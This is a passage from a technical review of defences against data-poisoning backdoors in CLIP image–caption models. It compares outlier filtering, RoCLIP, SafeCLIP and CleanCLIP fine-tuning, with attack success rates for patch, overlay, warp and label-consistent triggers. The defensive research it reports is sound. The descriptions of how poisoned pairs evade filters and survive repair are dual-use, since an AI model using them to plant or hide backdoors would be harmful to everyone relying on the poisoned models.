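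This is partly because many of the discarded pairs were useless. Some of the highest-ranked pictures were placeholders reading "this image is no longer available", still paired with the original pictures' captions. But such a filter might also remove genuine pictures of unusual subjects, and that loss would hardly show in average accuracy on common benchmarks.

### Looking for isolated images

Huang and colleagues look for images with few close neighbours in embedding space. The poisoned images all share a strong feature, the trigger, so training moves them to a separate region far from other images. When a defender compares a poisoned image with a small random sample of the data, the sample will rarely contain another poisoned image, so even the nearest neighbours will usually be far away. Poisoned images are therefore easier to detect this way when they are rare, even though rarity makes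 clustering hard.

The procedure needs no class labels or trusted clean data:

1. Train CLIP on the untrusted data in the usual way.
2. Compare the embedding of each image with those of the images and captions in a random batch of 2,048 pairs, and find its 16 nearest neighbours.
3. Score how isolated the image is.
4. Discard the pairs with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

The simplest score is the distance to the 16th neighbour, called $k\text{-dist}$ with $k=16$. But some clean images also lie in sparse regions, for example because their subject is rare. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) therefore compares an image $q$ with its own neighbours:

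$$\text{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in NN_k(q)}\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)},$$

where $NN_k(q)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours. If the 16th neighbour of a poisoned image is 1.2 away, and each neighbour's own 16th neighbour is only 0.6 away, the score is 2. A clean picture of a rare subject might have a distance of 0.9, but if its neighbours do too, its score is 1.

A third score, dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), raises each ratio to the power of the number of dimensions around the neighbour. Doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 4 in two dimensions and by 32 in five, so the same ratio of distances implies a much larger difference in density in higher dimensions.

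The next table gives the AUROC on CC3M with a ResNet-50 image encoder. The poison rate was 0.01% for the patch, 0.07% for the label-consistent attack and 0.1% otherwise. The Blended trigger was a faint picture of Hello Kitty instead of noise. Cognitive Distillation, also from work on classifiers, searches for the smallest part of an image that gives the same output. Isolation forest is a general outlier detector that uses the whole batch rather than an image's neighbourhood.

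| Detector | BadNet | Label-consistent | Blended | WaNet | Hours on four GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 27.9% | 63.5% | 60.1% | 56.1% | 4.1 |
| Cognitive Distillation | 97.2% | 48.7% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 11.2 |
| Isolation forest | 99.7% | 94.0% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 0.3 |
| Distance to 16th neighbour | 99.8% | 96.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.2 |
| SLOF | 99.9% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.2 |
| DAO | 99.9% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.2 |

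The difference between 99.9% and 97.1% has a large effect on how much clean data a defender loses. To find 95% of the patch poison with SLOF, a defender has to discard only 0.25% of the clean pairs, compared with 11.2% for label-consistent poison. The detector also did worse on label-consistent poison in two other datasets, CC12M and RedCaps, with an AUROC of about 89%. Presumably, an image of a banana with a square on it stays closer to other banana images than a dog with the same square does to other dog images, but Huang and colleagues do not test this.

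Discarding the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores nevertheless cut the ASR for label-consistent poisoning from 95.0% to 0.0%. Huang and colleagues had 2.3 million of the CC3M pairs, because some links had expired, and about 1,600 of those pairs were poisoned in this test. Roughly 80 or more poisoned pairs must have survived the filter. That was evidently too few for a label-consistent backdoor, although 75 pairs with changed captions had been enough for a backdoor in Bansal and colleagues' work.

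Discarding 1% of the data was enough against the patch. Two attacks still partly worked after 10% was removed. A photo filter that changes the colours of the whole picture had an ASR of 9.6%, and an attack with three triggers for three targets had an ASR of 15.0%.

Detection was less reliable with a vision transformer. SLOF's AUROC was 96.4% for the patch and 88.4% for the Hello Kitty overlay; the plain distance reached 99.7% on the overlay. SLOF's AUROC fell to 71.5% for label-consistent poisoning, though that backdoor had an ASR of 19.0% on the transformer. Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with a ResNet and then training whatever model the defender wants. This should work as long as the ResNet learns the same backdoor.

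They also varied the poison rate of the patch from 0.01% to 10%. SLOF stayed at or above 99.8% up to a rate of 5%, then fell to 63.0% at 10%. Raising $k$ from 16 to 256 brought it back to nearly 100%. At 10%, a batch of 2,048 contains about 200 poisoned images, so all 16 neighbours of a poisoned image can be poisoned too, which makes it look normal. But a batch at 5% already contains about 100 poisoned images, and SLOF still scored at least 99.8%, so the rarity of poisoned images can't fully explain the results. Perhaps poisoned images also lie farther from one another than clean images of similar subjects do.

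Detection takes about 15 minutes on four GPUs, not counting the training of the first model. One training run took about 100 GPU-hours, so a defender who cleans the data and then trains again uses roughly twice the usual compute.

In the one test that Huang and colleagues ran, an attack designed to lower the outlier scores did not make detection worse. A more serious weakness is that the method scores only the images. *ToxicTextCLIP* poisoned the captions, and when a poisoned caption is attached to an ordinary picture, there is no unusual image to detect.

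### The birthday cakes again

Huang and colleagues used the DAO ranking to find the repeated birthday cakes in CC3M. To check whether their method of recovering the cake trigger would produce a strong trigger for any caption, they ran it twice for "a photo of great white shark". The resulting patterns had attack success rates of 45.37% and 13.09%, compared with 92.38% for the cake trigger on their own model.

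The comparison favours the cake because each search for it started from one of the cake pictures, while the searches for the shark started from random values. This makes it less surprising that a cake emerged from both models. A fairer control would have started from a photograph of a shark. The high ASRs also have a possible innocent explanation, since a model that matches a picture containing a birthday cake to a caption about a birthday cake is partly right. The repeated pairs are certainly in the data, and the models respond strongly to the cake, but it is less certain that this response goes beyond ordinary recognition of cakes.

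### Adding a self-supervised loss

Some defences leave the poison in the dataset and try to stop the model from learning it. Bansal and colleagues tried the simplest version, which adds a self-supervised loss to CLIP's own. This loss pulls each image's representation towards that of an altered copy and away from those of other images, and does the same for captions. It encourages the model to learn about images independently of their captions.

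| Poisoning | ASR, CLIP loss only | ASR, with self-supervised loss |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.94% | 90.72% |
| Blended | 99.45% | 99.16% |
| WaNet | 99.17% | 88.42% |
| Label-consistent | 83.58% | 0.01% |

The first three rows make sense. If a dog photo has a square on it, an altered copy usually still has the square, so the self-supervised loss does little to teach the model to ignore it. The CLIP loss also still pulls the photo's embedding towards that of the banana caption.

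Bansal and colleagues don't explain the last row. A likely reason is that the model can fit label-consistent poison without the trigger, because the banana already matches its caption. A modest push towards the features of the whole picture might then make the model ignore the square. If so, the correct caption that hides the poison from a detector also makes the backdoor easier to prevent.

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 pairs, 150 of which carried a patch and a false caption. The ASR was 49% both with and without the self-supervised loss. In a later paper, they write that the extra loss can increase the ASR during training on poisoned data and cite this work as confirmation, but its published figures show no increase.

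### RoCLIP: borrowing another picture's caption

RoCLIP, the defence that Yang and colleagues proposed, replaces the captions during part of the training. It relies on an observation about the first few epochs. Thousands of clean dog pictures have captions about dogs, and they all push the model in much the same direction, so dogs and dog captions quickly move together. A dog with a banana caption gets no such help, and the similarity between that picture and its caption grows more slowly. (ABL assumes the reverse, that the model learns poisoned examples first. The AUROC of 27.9% for the patch favours Yang and colleagues.)

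Training proceeds as follows:

1. Keep a pool of caption embeddings equal to about 2% of the dataset, and replace the oldest with new ones after each batch.
2. Alter every image by cropping, flipping, recolouring or blurring it, and every caption by swapping, deleting or replacing words.
3. In every third epoch, match each image to the most similar caption in the pool instead of its own.
4. In the other epochs, match the altered images to their own altered captions.

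In the third epoch, a poisoned picture of a dog will probably get a caption about a dog, but the model still trains on the false caption in the other two. Yang and colleagues argue that an attack succeeds only if the model consistently trains on the poisoned pairs, though they later wrote that training on them once can be enough.

In training on a million CC3M pairs, 150 of them poisoned with a patch, RoCLIP reduced the attack success rate from 78% to 0%. Its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 6.6%, almost a third below ordinary CLIP's 9.6%, although Yang and colleagues describe the two methods' zero-shot accuracy as similar. Classifiers trained on RoCLIP's embeddings usually improved, mainly because of the altered images.

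A further experiment with 100,000 pairs tested the two parts of the method separately:

| Training | ASR, patch trigger | Success of attacks on single pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 42.3% | 75% |
| Altered images and captions only | 0.33% | 12.5% |
| Caption pool only | 0.67% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Either part alone was enough to stop the patch. The patch was always in the top left corner, where a random crop will often remove it, so the altered images may be less effective against a trigger that covers the whole picture. In the same setting, the full method reduced label-consistent poisoning from 97.3% to 0%. The pool probably contributed little, because a banana with a square on it would still get a caption about bananas.

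RoCLIP can withstand more poison if the model trains on borrowed captions every second epoch. With this setting, attacks on single pictures succeeded only 12.5% of the time at a poison rate of 1%, but zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 34.9% to 21.3%. Yang and colleagues also stopped training after 24 epochs because longer training makes the model easier to poison.

### SafeCLIP: deciding which captions to trust

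RoCLIP's loss of accuracy led the same team to a second defence. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, proposed SafeCLIP, which trains on a picture and its caption together only once they seem to match. After a single epoch of ordinary training at a poison rate of 0.01%, they could no longer separate poisoned pairs from clean ones by similarity. SafeCLIP therefore begins without matching pictures to captions at all:

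1. Train the image and text encoders separately for five epochs with a self-supervised loss. Dogs move closer to dogs, and banana captions to banana captions.
2. Train on all the pairs with the CLIP loss for one epoch, at a hundredth of the usual learning rate. This loosely connects groups of pictures with groups of captions.
3. Measure the similarity of each picture to its caption and fit two normal distributions to the results. A pair goes into the "safe" set if it has a probability above 0.9 of belonging to the distribution with the higher average.
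4. Continue training with the CLIP loss on the safe set and the self-supervised loss on everything else.
5. After each epoch, rank all the pairs again and enlarge the safe set by 1% of the data.

Unlike the self-supervised loss Bansal and colleagues used, this one draws an altered copy of an image towards the original's nearest neighbour in a pool of other images, so that pictures with the same patch do not cluster together.

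When 0.05% of CC3M was poisoned, the first safe set contained 17.8% of the pairs. Its published poison rate was 0.000606%, which means it included about three of the 1,500 poisoned pairs. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 would let a defender start with much more data, but in a test on a million pairs this raised the safe set's poison rate about 17-fold.

The single slow epoch in step 2 seems to matter a great deal. In attacks on single pictures, about 0.1% of the poison entered the safe set after one such epoch, compared with 12.3% when Yang and colleagues skipped it and 6.8% when they ran two. Yet the attack success rate was still 0% when they used a learning rate ten times higher for the single epoch. It is odd that a second slow epoch should do more harm than the higher learning rate, unless the later rankings removed the poison again.

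Yang and colleagues report these results for models trained on CC3M:

| Poisoning | Poison rate | ASR, ordinary CLIP | ASR, SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 0.05% | 100% | 0% |
| Label-consistent | 0.15% | 58.3% | 0% |
| Blended | 0.15% | 100% | 0.3% |
| WaNet | 0.15% | 96% | 0% |

SafeCLIP reached 18.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, against 19.4% for ordinary CLIP and 5.8% for RoCLIP. The comparison somewhat disadvantages RoCLIP, which trained for 24 epochs while the others trained for 48. SafeCLIP added about 30% to the training time.

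Yang and colleagues report that at a poison rate of 0.5%, they could not separate most of the poisoned pairs after the first two steps. They suggest that a small trusted set of pairs would help. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, criticises SafeCLIP for putting more than 70% of the clean data in the risky set at this rate. That figure alone is weak evidence against SafeCLIP, because even when the method works well, it leaves more than 80% of CC3M out of its first safe set and admits more of the data as training goes on. Poison entering the safe set is a greater concern than clean data being left out.

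### The defences compared

Huang and colleagues retested both training defences on their own poisoned versions of CC3M and compared them with filtering. The last row gives results for training on the filtered data with an added self-supervised loss. Clean accuracy is shown as a range over the five attacks.

| Defence | BadNet | Label-consistent | Blended | WaNet | Three triggers, three targets | Clean accuracy |
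|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 95.0% | 75.9% | 83.8% | 74.7% | 16.2–17.1% |
| RoCLIP | 0.1% | 0.0% | 51.4% | 13.4% | 13.9% | 12.2–12.8% |
| SafeCLIP | 0.0% | 19.9% | 53.6% | 9.4% | 30.9% | 17.0–17.6% |
| Discard 10% by DAO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 15.0% | 15.8–16.7% |
| Discard 10%, add self-supervised loss | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 17.4–17.6% |

The largest disagreement with Yang and colleagues is over the Blended attack, for which they reported an ASR of 0% with RoCLIP and 0.3% with SafeCLIP. The choice of overlay may explain the difference, because cropping and recolouring could destroy faint noise more easily than the outline of Hello Kitty. Huang and colleagues were also promoting a competing method, so an independent test with both overlays would be useful.

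SafeCLIP's weaker result on label-consistent poisoning is easier to understand, because its safe set consists of pairs whose image and caption match well, and label-consistent poisoned pairs also match. When Huang and colleagues used SafeCLIP's similarity scores to detect these pairs, the AUROC was 46.9%, slightly worse than chance. For the patch it was 83.4%, which is poor for cleaning a whole dataset but may be enough to choose a small safe set.

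The self-supervised loss did little against most of the poison when Bansal and colleagues trained on the full dataset, but after filtering, it reduced the three-trigger attack's success rate from 15.0% to 0.2%. The loss may work only once most of the poison has been removed. This is a guess, because the two teams used different versions of the loss, but if it is right, defenders have a reason to combine the loss with filtering.

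All these methods assume that poisoned pairs differ measurably from clean ones at some stage of training. *BadCLIP++* (2026) reports an attack that got poisoned pairs past some filters and kept an attack success rate of 97–100% against training defences including RoCLIP and SafeCLIP.

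## Spurious association: how CleanCLIP tries to break it

CleanCLIP is meant for people who already have a backdoored CLIP model. Someone who downloaded the model cannot filter its training data or change the training procedure, and a developer who discovers the backdoor after an expensive training run may not want to start again. The defender instead trains the finished model a little further (fine-tunes it) on image–caption pairs that they trust.

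### The tie between trigger and caption

Bansal and colleagues describe a backdoor in CLIP as a false association between a trigger in the images and a target in the captions. The model can learn this association only from images and captions together, so training each encoder on its own kind of data should weaken it. CleanCLIP does this with a self-supervised loss, which does not reward linking a trigger, such as a patch of noise, to a target, such as a fruit. It also applies the ordinary CLIP loss to clean pairs at the same time, which keeps images matched to captions that describe them.

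To see how the association affects the embeddings, Bansal and colleagues added the Blended overlay to copies of 500 ImageNet photographs and measured the distance between the embeddings of each original and its copy. They used the distance $d = 2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\cos\theta$ is the cosine similarity, so $d$ is 0 for identical embeddings and 2 for embeddings at right angles.

| Model | Distance between image and triggered copy | Cosine similarity |
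|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Poisoned | 1.62 | 0.19 |
| Poisoned, then CleanCLIP | 0.57 | 0.715 |

The overlay changes the picture, so even an unpoisoned model gives the two copies somewhat different embeddings. In the poisoned model, their similarity is 0.19, hardly more than the 0.1 that Carlini and Terzis found typical of two unrelated images in their own model, so the embedding has lost almost everything about what the picture shows. CleanCLIP removes about 86% of the extra distance that poisoning adds.

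The triggered images in the poisoned model were not close to real bananas either. Photographs of bananas stayed among the other clean photographs, at a distance of 1.5 from the triggered images (a similarity of 0.25). This fits the idea that the model associates the trigger with the caption, because the CLIP loss never compares one image with another. After CleanCLIP, the distance to the bananas was 0.5, slightly less than the distance between the triggered images and their own originals. That would be strange in a repaired model, but the two averages may not cover comparable images.

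The association also formed early. In models trained on 300 poisoned pairs, the similarity between a poisoned image and its caption rose much faster than the similarity within clean pairs. Yang and colleagues assumed the opposite when they designed RoCLIP, and the result is hard to reconcile with the high losses that Huang and colleagues measured for patch poison. Bansal and colleagues tried to use this difference in speed to detect poisoned pairs during training, but no single epoch worked across their tests. In one test, they found 368 of 1,000 poisoned pairs, and the other 632 were enough for an ASR of 98.53%.

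### What the defender needs

CleanCLIP needs clean data, since the same combination of losses stopped only one of the four backdoors when the model trained on poisoned data. Bansal and colleagues assumed that their copy of CC3M, downloaded in January 2022, was clean before they poisoned it. It contained none of their own triggers, but it may have contained others. If Huang and colleagues are right that repeated birthday-cake pairs make up 0.03% of CC3M, a random sample of 100,000 pairs would contain about 30 of them, and fine-tuning on that sample would be unlikely to remove the model's response to the cake.

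The defender also needs the weights of both encoders. A customer who can only send pictures to somebody else's model cannot use the method.

The clean data contain no triggers, so the fine-tuning never directly penalises the model for responding to one. That response can change only as a side effect of changes in how the encoders process ordinary pictures and captions. The self-supervised loss can have this side effect only if its alterations disturb the trigger, or at least the features by which the model recognises it.

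In return, the defender doesn't have to know the trigger, the target label or the poison rate, and doesn't need the original training data.

### The objective and the procedure

Take a batch of $N$ clean pairs with embeddings $I_j$ and $T_j$, and write $\tilde{I}_j$ and $\tilde{T}_j$ for the embeddings of an altered copy of the $j$-th image and of the $j$-th caption. The self-supervised loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle I_j,\tilde{I}_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\langle I_j,\tilde{I}_k\rangle/\tau}}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle T_j,\tilde{T}_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\langle T_j,\tilde{T}_k\rangle/\tau}}\right).$$

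It has the same form as the CLIP loss, except that each image has to pick out its own altered copy from among the altered images, and each caption its own altered copy from among the altered captions. No term compares an image with a caption. CleanCLIP minimises a weighted sum of the two losses,

$$\lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}},$$

with both weights set to 1 by default.

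Suppose a batch contains photographs of a banana and a yellow car, and the alteration inverts the colours, so that both copies are blue. If the encoder relies heavily on colour, the original banana might have a similarity of 0.5 with each blue copy. The probability of the right match is 0.5, and the loss term is 0.693. The encoder can reduce this loss by relying more on shape, which the inversion leaves intact. If the similarities become 0.8 with the blue banana and 0.4 with the blue car, then with $\tau = 0.1$ the probability rises to 0.98 and the loss term falls to 0.018.

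The alterations come from two existing tools. AutoAugment rotates, shears and recolours images, often drastically. EDA swaps, inserts, deletes or replaces words in captions. Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) argue in *Perturb and Recover* that such strong alterations suit captioned images badly, because a caption that mentions a colour or a position may no longer be true of the altered picture. This objection is weaker against CleanCLIP than against RoCLIP, because CleanCLIP never matches an altered picture to a caption. But CleanCLIP still trains the image encoder to rely less on colour, which captions often describe.

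The procedure is short:

1. Take 100,000 trusted pairs, about 3.3% of the size of CC3M.
2. For each batch of 64 pairs, make an altered copy of every image and every caption.
3. Compute both losses and update both encoders.
4. Continue for 10 epochs, starting at a learning rate of 0.00001, a fiftieth of the rate in the original training, and lowering it gradually.

The original training went through three million pairs 64 times, while the repair goes through 100,000 pairs ten times, which is about 0.5% as many pairs in total, counting repeats. Singh and colleagues estimate that each pair takes about 1.5 times as much computation as in ordinary CLIP training, because the encoders also have to process the altered copies.

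### Each loss on its own

Bansal and colleagues tested CleanCLIP on their four poisoned models and also fine-tuned each model with only one of the two losses. Each cell shows the ASR, then the clean accuracy.

| Loss used in fine-tuning | BadNet | Blended | WaNet | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 99.94% / 19.06% | 99.45% / 18.33% | 99.17% / 18.83% | 83.58% / 19.33% |
| CLIP loss only | 99.8% / 18.49% | 99.0% / 17.83% | 98.0% / 17.87% | 70.12% / 18.43% |
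| Self-supervised loss only | 0.9% / 13.05% | 0.5% / 11.09% | 0.02% / 12.79% | 0.9% / 13.43% |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 10.46% / 18.10% | 9.8% / 18.14% | 0.1% / 18.69% | 11.08% / 18.99% |

CleanCLIP lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point in every case. It nearly eliminated the WaNet backdoor and left the others working on about one image in ten. This is a large improvement, but an attacker who can choose among many images would still soon find one that works.

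The single-loss rows test the argument. The CLIP loss alone left three of the four backdoors almost untouched, as expected if clean pairs give the model no reason to change its response to a pattern they never contain. The self-supervised loss alone removed all four but also cut clean accuracy by about a third, presumably because nothing kept the images matched to their captions.

General damage to the model from the self-supervised loss is unlikely to fully explain why the backdoor stopped working. Zero-shot classification and the backdoor both depend on the match between images and captions, but clean accuracy fell by a third while the ASR fell by about 99%.

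When Bansal and colleagues added the self-supervised loss to the original training, it prevented the label-consistent backdoor, but fine-tuning on clean data with the same combination of losses left an ASR of 11.08%. For this attack at least, preventing the association seems easier than removing it.

The weight $\lambda_2$ sets the balance between the two losses. With $\lambda_1$ fixed at 1, Bansal and colleagues raised $\lambda_2$ from 0.5 to 8 on the Blended model, and the ASR fell at every step with little change in clean accuracy. On the BadNet model, the ASR was 10.46% at a weight of 1 and 7.7% at a weight of 8. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure the ASR to tune the weight, and so has some reason to choose a high one from the start.

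### Is it the loss or the learning rate?

Singh and colleagues dispute that the self-supervised loss removes the backdoor. They poisoned OpenAI's CLIP with a patch trigger that does not resemble AutoAugment's alterations, then ran CleanCLIP with various settings. The poisoned model had an attack success rate of 99.8% and a clean accuracy of 57.6%.

| Learning rate | Epochs | ASR | Clean accuracy |
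|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 5 | 89.1% | 55.5% |
| 0.00002 | 5 | 62.3% | 53.0% |
| 0.00002 | 10 | 33.0% | 49.7% |
| 0.00003 | 5 | 16.8% | 49.8% |

A higher learning rate or more epochs gave the model's weights more opportunity to move, which lowered both the ASR and clean accuracy. Raising $\lambda_2$ to as much as 1,000 left the ASR roughly constant and reduced clean accuracy. Singh and colleagues infer that CleanCLIP cleans a model only by moving it far from its original state, and that the self-supervised loss does not contribute.

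This goes too far. In the four tests by Bansal and colleagues, adding the self-supervised loss lowered the ASR from 99.8% to 10.46% for the patch and from 99.0% to 9.8% for the overlay. The extra loss may also move the weights farther at the same learning rate, since the model hasn't yet learned the new task, but Singh and colleagues' own work provides evidence against this explanation. When they added the pattern of a second trigger, which CleanCLIP had handled badly, to the list of alterations, the ASR after cleaning fell from 61.8% to 0.1%, and clean accuracy stayed at about 53%. A single extra alteration probably has little effect on how far the weights move overall, but it does make the encoder treat pictures with and without the pattern alike.

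The same extra alteration hardly helped against a third trigger, lowering the ASR only from 42.4% to 34.6%. So the self-supervised loss can remove a backdoor if the alterations disturb its trigger. Otherwise the defender depends on the general drift of the weights, which lowers accuracy. The alterations seem to disturb the random noise in the BadNet and Blended triggers. A defender cannot know whether they would also disturb an unknown trigger, and cannot list every possible pattern in advance.

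Singh and colleagues were proposing a competing defence, but they tuned CleanCLIP's learning rate, batch size and number of epochs on one of the difficult triggers before comparing the two defences. Many such comparisons involve less tuning of the competing method.

### How much clean data, and from where

Bansal and colleagues repeated the repair with fewer clean pairs from CC3M. The figures are the ASR after CleanCLIP.

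| Clean pairs | BadNet | Blended | WaNet | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53.00% | 5.9% | 0.16% | 27.52% |
| 50,000 | 50.32% | 1.74% | 0.02% | 20.28% |
| 100,000 | 10.46% | 7.2% | 0.1% | 11.08% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 18% and 19% throughout. The two attacks with a visible patch needed the most data, although a patch is by far the easiest trigger for a person to notice. This may be because recolouring and shearing change a faint overlay or a slight warp everywhere at once but leave a patch recognisable, which would fit the argument. Bansal and colleagues do not test this.

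Differences of a few points in this table probably mean little. The Blended ASR with 100,000 pairs is 7.2% here but 9.8% in the main results, for what appears to be the same experiment, and the lowest Blended ASR in the table is with 50,000 pairs. The larger differences may come from the number of updates rather than the amount of data. If every run lasted the default ten epochs, the model trained on 10,000 pairs received a tenth as many updates as the one trained on 100,000. Training on the small set for 100 epochs would have separated the two effects.

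A larger model may need more clean data. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GARD*, tested CleanCLIP on a poisoned copy of OpenAI's CLIP with a vision transformer. With 500,000 pairs from CC3M, it reduced the ASR of a patch attack from 99.92% to 31.46%. With 20,000 ImageNet images, 20 from each class, the ASR barely changed, at 99.79%. The ASR of the Blended attack fell to 0.12% with the larger set and 33.40% with the smaller. The sets also differ in source and in the number of updates they allow over ten epochs, so the gap is not due to size alone. Still, these results give a defender with a few thousand trusted images little reason to expect CleanCLIP to work.

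The clean pairs don't have to come from the dataset the model was trained on. Bansal and colleagues also used 100,000 pairs from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes, and from SBU Captions, a collection of captioned web photographs.

| Poisoning | ASR, no defence | ASR, CC3M | ASR, MSCOCO | ASR, SBU Captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.94% | 10.46% | 29.31% | 2.5% |
| Blended | 99.45% | 9.8% | 0% | 19.74% |
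| WaNet | 99.17% | 0.1% | 3.79% | 5.4% |
| Label-consistent | 83.58% | 11.08% | 5.96% | 0.04% |

The averages for the two outside sources, 9.76% and 6.92%, are close to CC3M's. The individual figures vary widely, with no obvious pattern. MSCOCO did worst on the patch and best on the overlay, and SBU Captions did the reverse.

In these runs, clean accuracy fell by three to four points, to about 15%. Bansal and colleagues attribute the loss to differences between the datasets. But they also raised $\lambda_2$ to 8 and used a learning rate of 0.0005, which is 50 times the rate used for CC3M and the same as in the original training. The higher learning rate alone might explain the lower accuracy and, given the results on learning rates above, some of the cleaning as well.

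### Rarer poison is easier to remove

The number of poisoned pairs affects the repair as well as the attack. Bansal and colleagues varied this number in a training set of three million pairs, then held it at 1,500 while shrinking the training set. They used the BadNet patch to backdoor every model.

| Poisoned pairs | Training pairs | Poison rate | ASR before | ASR after CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
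| 75 | 3 million | 0.0025% | 95.26% | 2.38% |
| 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | 98.1% | 3.66% |
| 1,500 | 3 million | 0.05% | 99.94% | 7.7% |
| 1,500 | 1.5 million | 0.1% | 98.85% | 10.91% |
| 1,500 | 500,000 | 0.3% | 99.73% | 24.66% |

The backdoors were about equally strong before the repair, but the ASR that remained afterwards rose steadily with the poison rate. Testing for the backdoor would therefore not have predicted how hard it was to remove. The last three rows have the same number of poisoned pairs and differ only in the amount of clean data. Carlini and Terzis had found that additional clean data barely weakened a backdoor once there were enough poisoned pairs, but it does seem to make the backdoor easier to remove later.

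The first three rows used a $\lambda_2$ of 8. For the smaller training sets, the published description gives 8 in one place and 1 in another. Bansal and colleagues report that raising the weight from 1 to 8 lowered the last figure to 14%, so part of the trend in the table may come from the settings. The models trained on less data were presumably also weaker, which could affect the repair too.

If the trend holds at larger scale, it favours the defender, because a few hundred poisoned pairs in a web-sized dataset would be a very low poison rate. But Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) argue in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective* that the way the model was trained also matters.

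### OpenAI's CLIP

A model with a clean accuracy of 19% is of little practical use, so Bansal and colleagues also tried to repair their poisoned copy of OpenAI's CLIP. OpenAI had trained the original on 400 million pairs, and they had poisoned the copy through further training. To repair it, they fine-tuned it on 250,000 clean pairs from CC3M at a tenth of their usual learning rate. This reduced the ASR from 94.6% to 17%, and clean accuracy from 58.4% to 57%.

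They did not report what the CLIP loss alone would have achieved on this model. Wang and colleagues ran that comparison on their own poisoned copies, and Singh and colleagues also tested CleanCLIP independently. All the results below are for a patch of random noise or a similar simple patch.

| Test | Image encoder | Clean pairs | ASR before | ASR, plain fine-tuning | ASR, CleanCLIP | Clean accuracy before and after CleanCLIP |
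|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 250,000 | 94.6% | not reported | 17% | 58.4%, 57% |
| Singh and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 250,000 | 99.2% | not reported | 14.5% | 57.5%, 53.0% |
| Singh and colleagues | vision transformer | 250,000 | 89.9% | not reported | 6.4% | 59.6%, 55.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 500,000 | 99.47% | 35.55% | 21.95% | 58.94%, 52.74% |
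| Wang and colleagues | vision transformer | 500,000 | 99.92% | 44.09% | 31.46% | 60.03%, 54.91% |

The independent tests confirm that CleanCLIP greatly weakens a simple patch backdoor in a strong model, but usually doesn't remove it completely. Clean accuracy fell by four to six points in these tests, compared with one or two in the original paper. A plausible reason is that Bansal and colleagues used a lower learning rate. Much of the drop also doesn't come from the self-supervised objective, since plain fine-tuning alone lowered the transformer's accuracy by 3.6 points in Wang and colleagues' tests. CC3M is small and noisy compared with OpenAI's data, and further training on it probably makes a good model worse whatever the objective.

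The results for plain fine-tuning are more surprising. On the small models trained from scratch, the CLIP loss alone had left the patch at 99.8%. Here it removed more than half of the backdoor. On the ResNet, it reduced the Blended attack from 99.20% to 0.19%, which left CleanCLIP almost nothing to improve. Wang and colleagues used five times as many clean pairs as the original experiment, which may be enough to explain the difference. A backdoor added to a finished model through brief further training may also be shallower than one learned from the beginning, and so easier to remove with any further training. If so, tests on OpenAI's CLIP somewhat overstate how well every repair method would work against an attacker who poisoned the original data.

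The self-supervised loss still helped in most cases. Across six attacks and two encoders, CleanCLIP had a lower ASR than plain fine-tuning in 11 of the 12 combinations, though its clean accuracy was about two points lower on average. The largest gain was for the Blended attack on the transformer, where plain fine-tuning left an ASR of 75.71% and CleanCLIP left 0.12%. On the same encoder, however, CleanCLIP left an ASR of 77.48% against a trigger optimised for the attack.

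A model with a low ASR may still fail to recognise what a triggered picture shows. Singh and colleagues tested this by having the ResNet model choose the best caption for each of 5,000 photographs. After CleanCLIP, its first choice was correct for 44.3% of the clean photographs, but for only 32.5% with the patch added and 18.4% with the Blended trigger. Yet the Blended trigger produced the answer "banana" on only 19.5% of ImageNet pictures. Some of the drop in correct captions is ordinary damage from the noise, which would lower an unpoisoned model's score too. The rest suggests that the trigger can still weaken the match between a picture and its meaning without making the model choose the target.

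### Fine-tuning on labelled images

A defender who only wants to sort pictures into a fixed set of classes can drop the captions and train the poisoned image encoder as an ordinary classifier, which is simpler. Bansal and colleagues did this for ten epochs on 50,000 labelled ImageNet photographs, 50 from each class. The ASR was 0% for BadNet, Blended and WaNet and 0.17% for label-consistent poisoning. Accuracy on clean images was 40–41%, about twice the original model's zero-shot accuracy, because the encoder had now trained on labels for the test task.

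The encoder itself has to change to remove the backdoor, since a small classifier trained with the new labels on the unchanged poisoned encoder still had an ASR of 89.81%. Supervised fine-tuning changes the encoder a lot, because the learning rate is ten times higher than in CleanCLIP and the task is new. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model loses much of what it had learned before, including the backdoor.

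That explanation fits the experiments with fewer labels.

| Labelled images | Average clean accuracy | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 12.7% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 21.85% | 0% |
| 50,000 | 41.01% | about 0% |

Fine-tuning on five images per class removed every backdoor, but the resulting classifier was less accurate than the zero-shot model had been without any labels. The amount of poison also made little difference to the defence. The ASR after supervised fine-tuning never exceeded 0.24% with 75 to 1,500 poisoned pairs and training sets of 500,000 to three million pairs.

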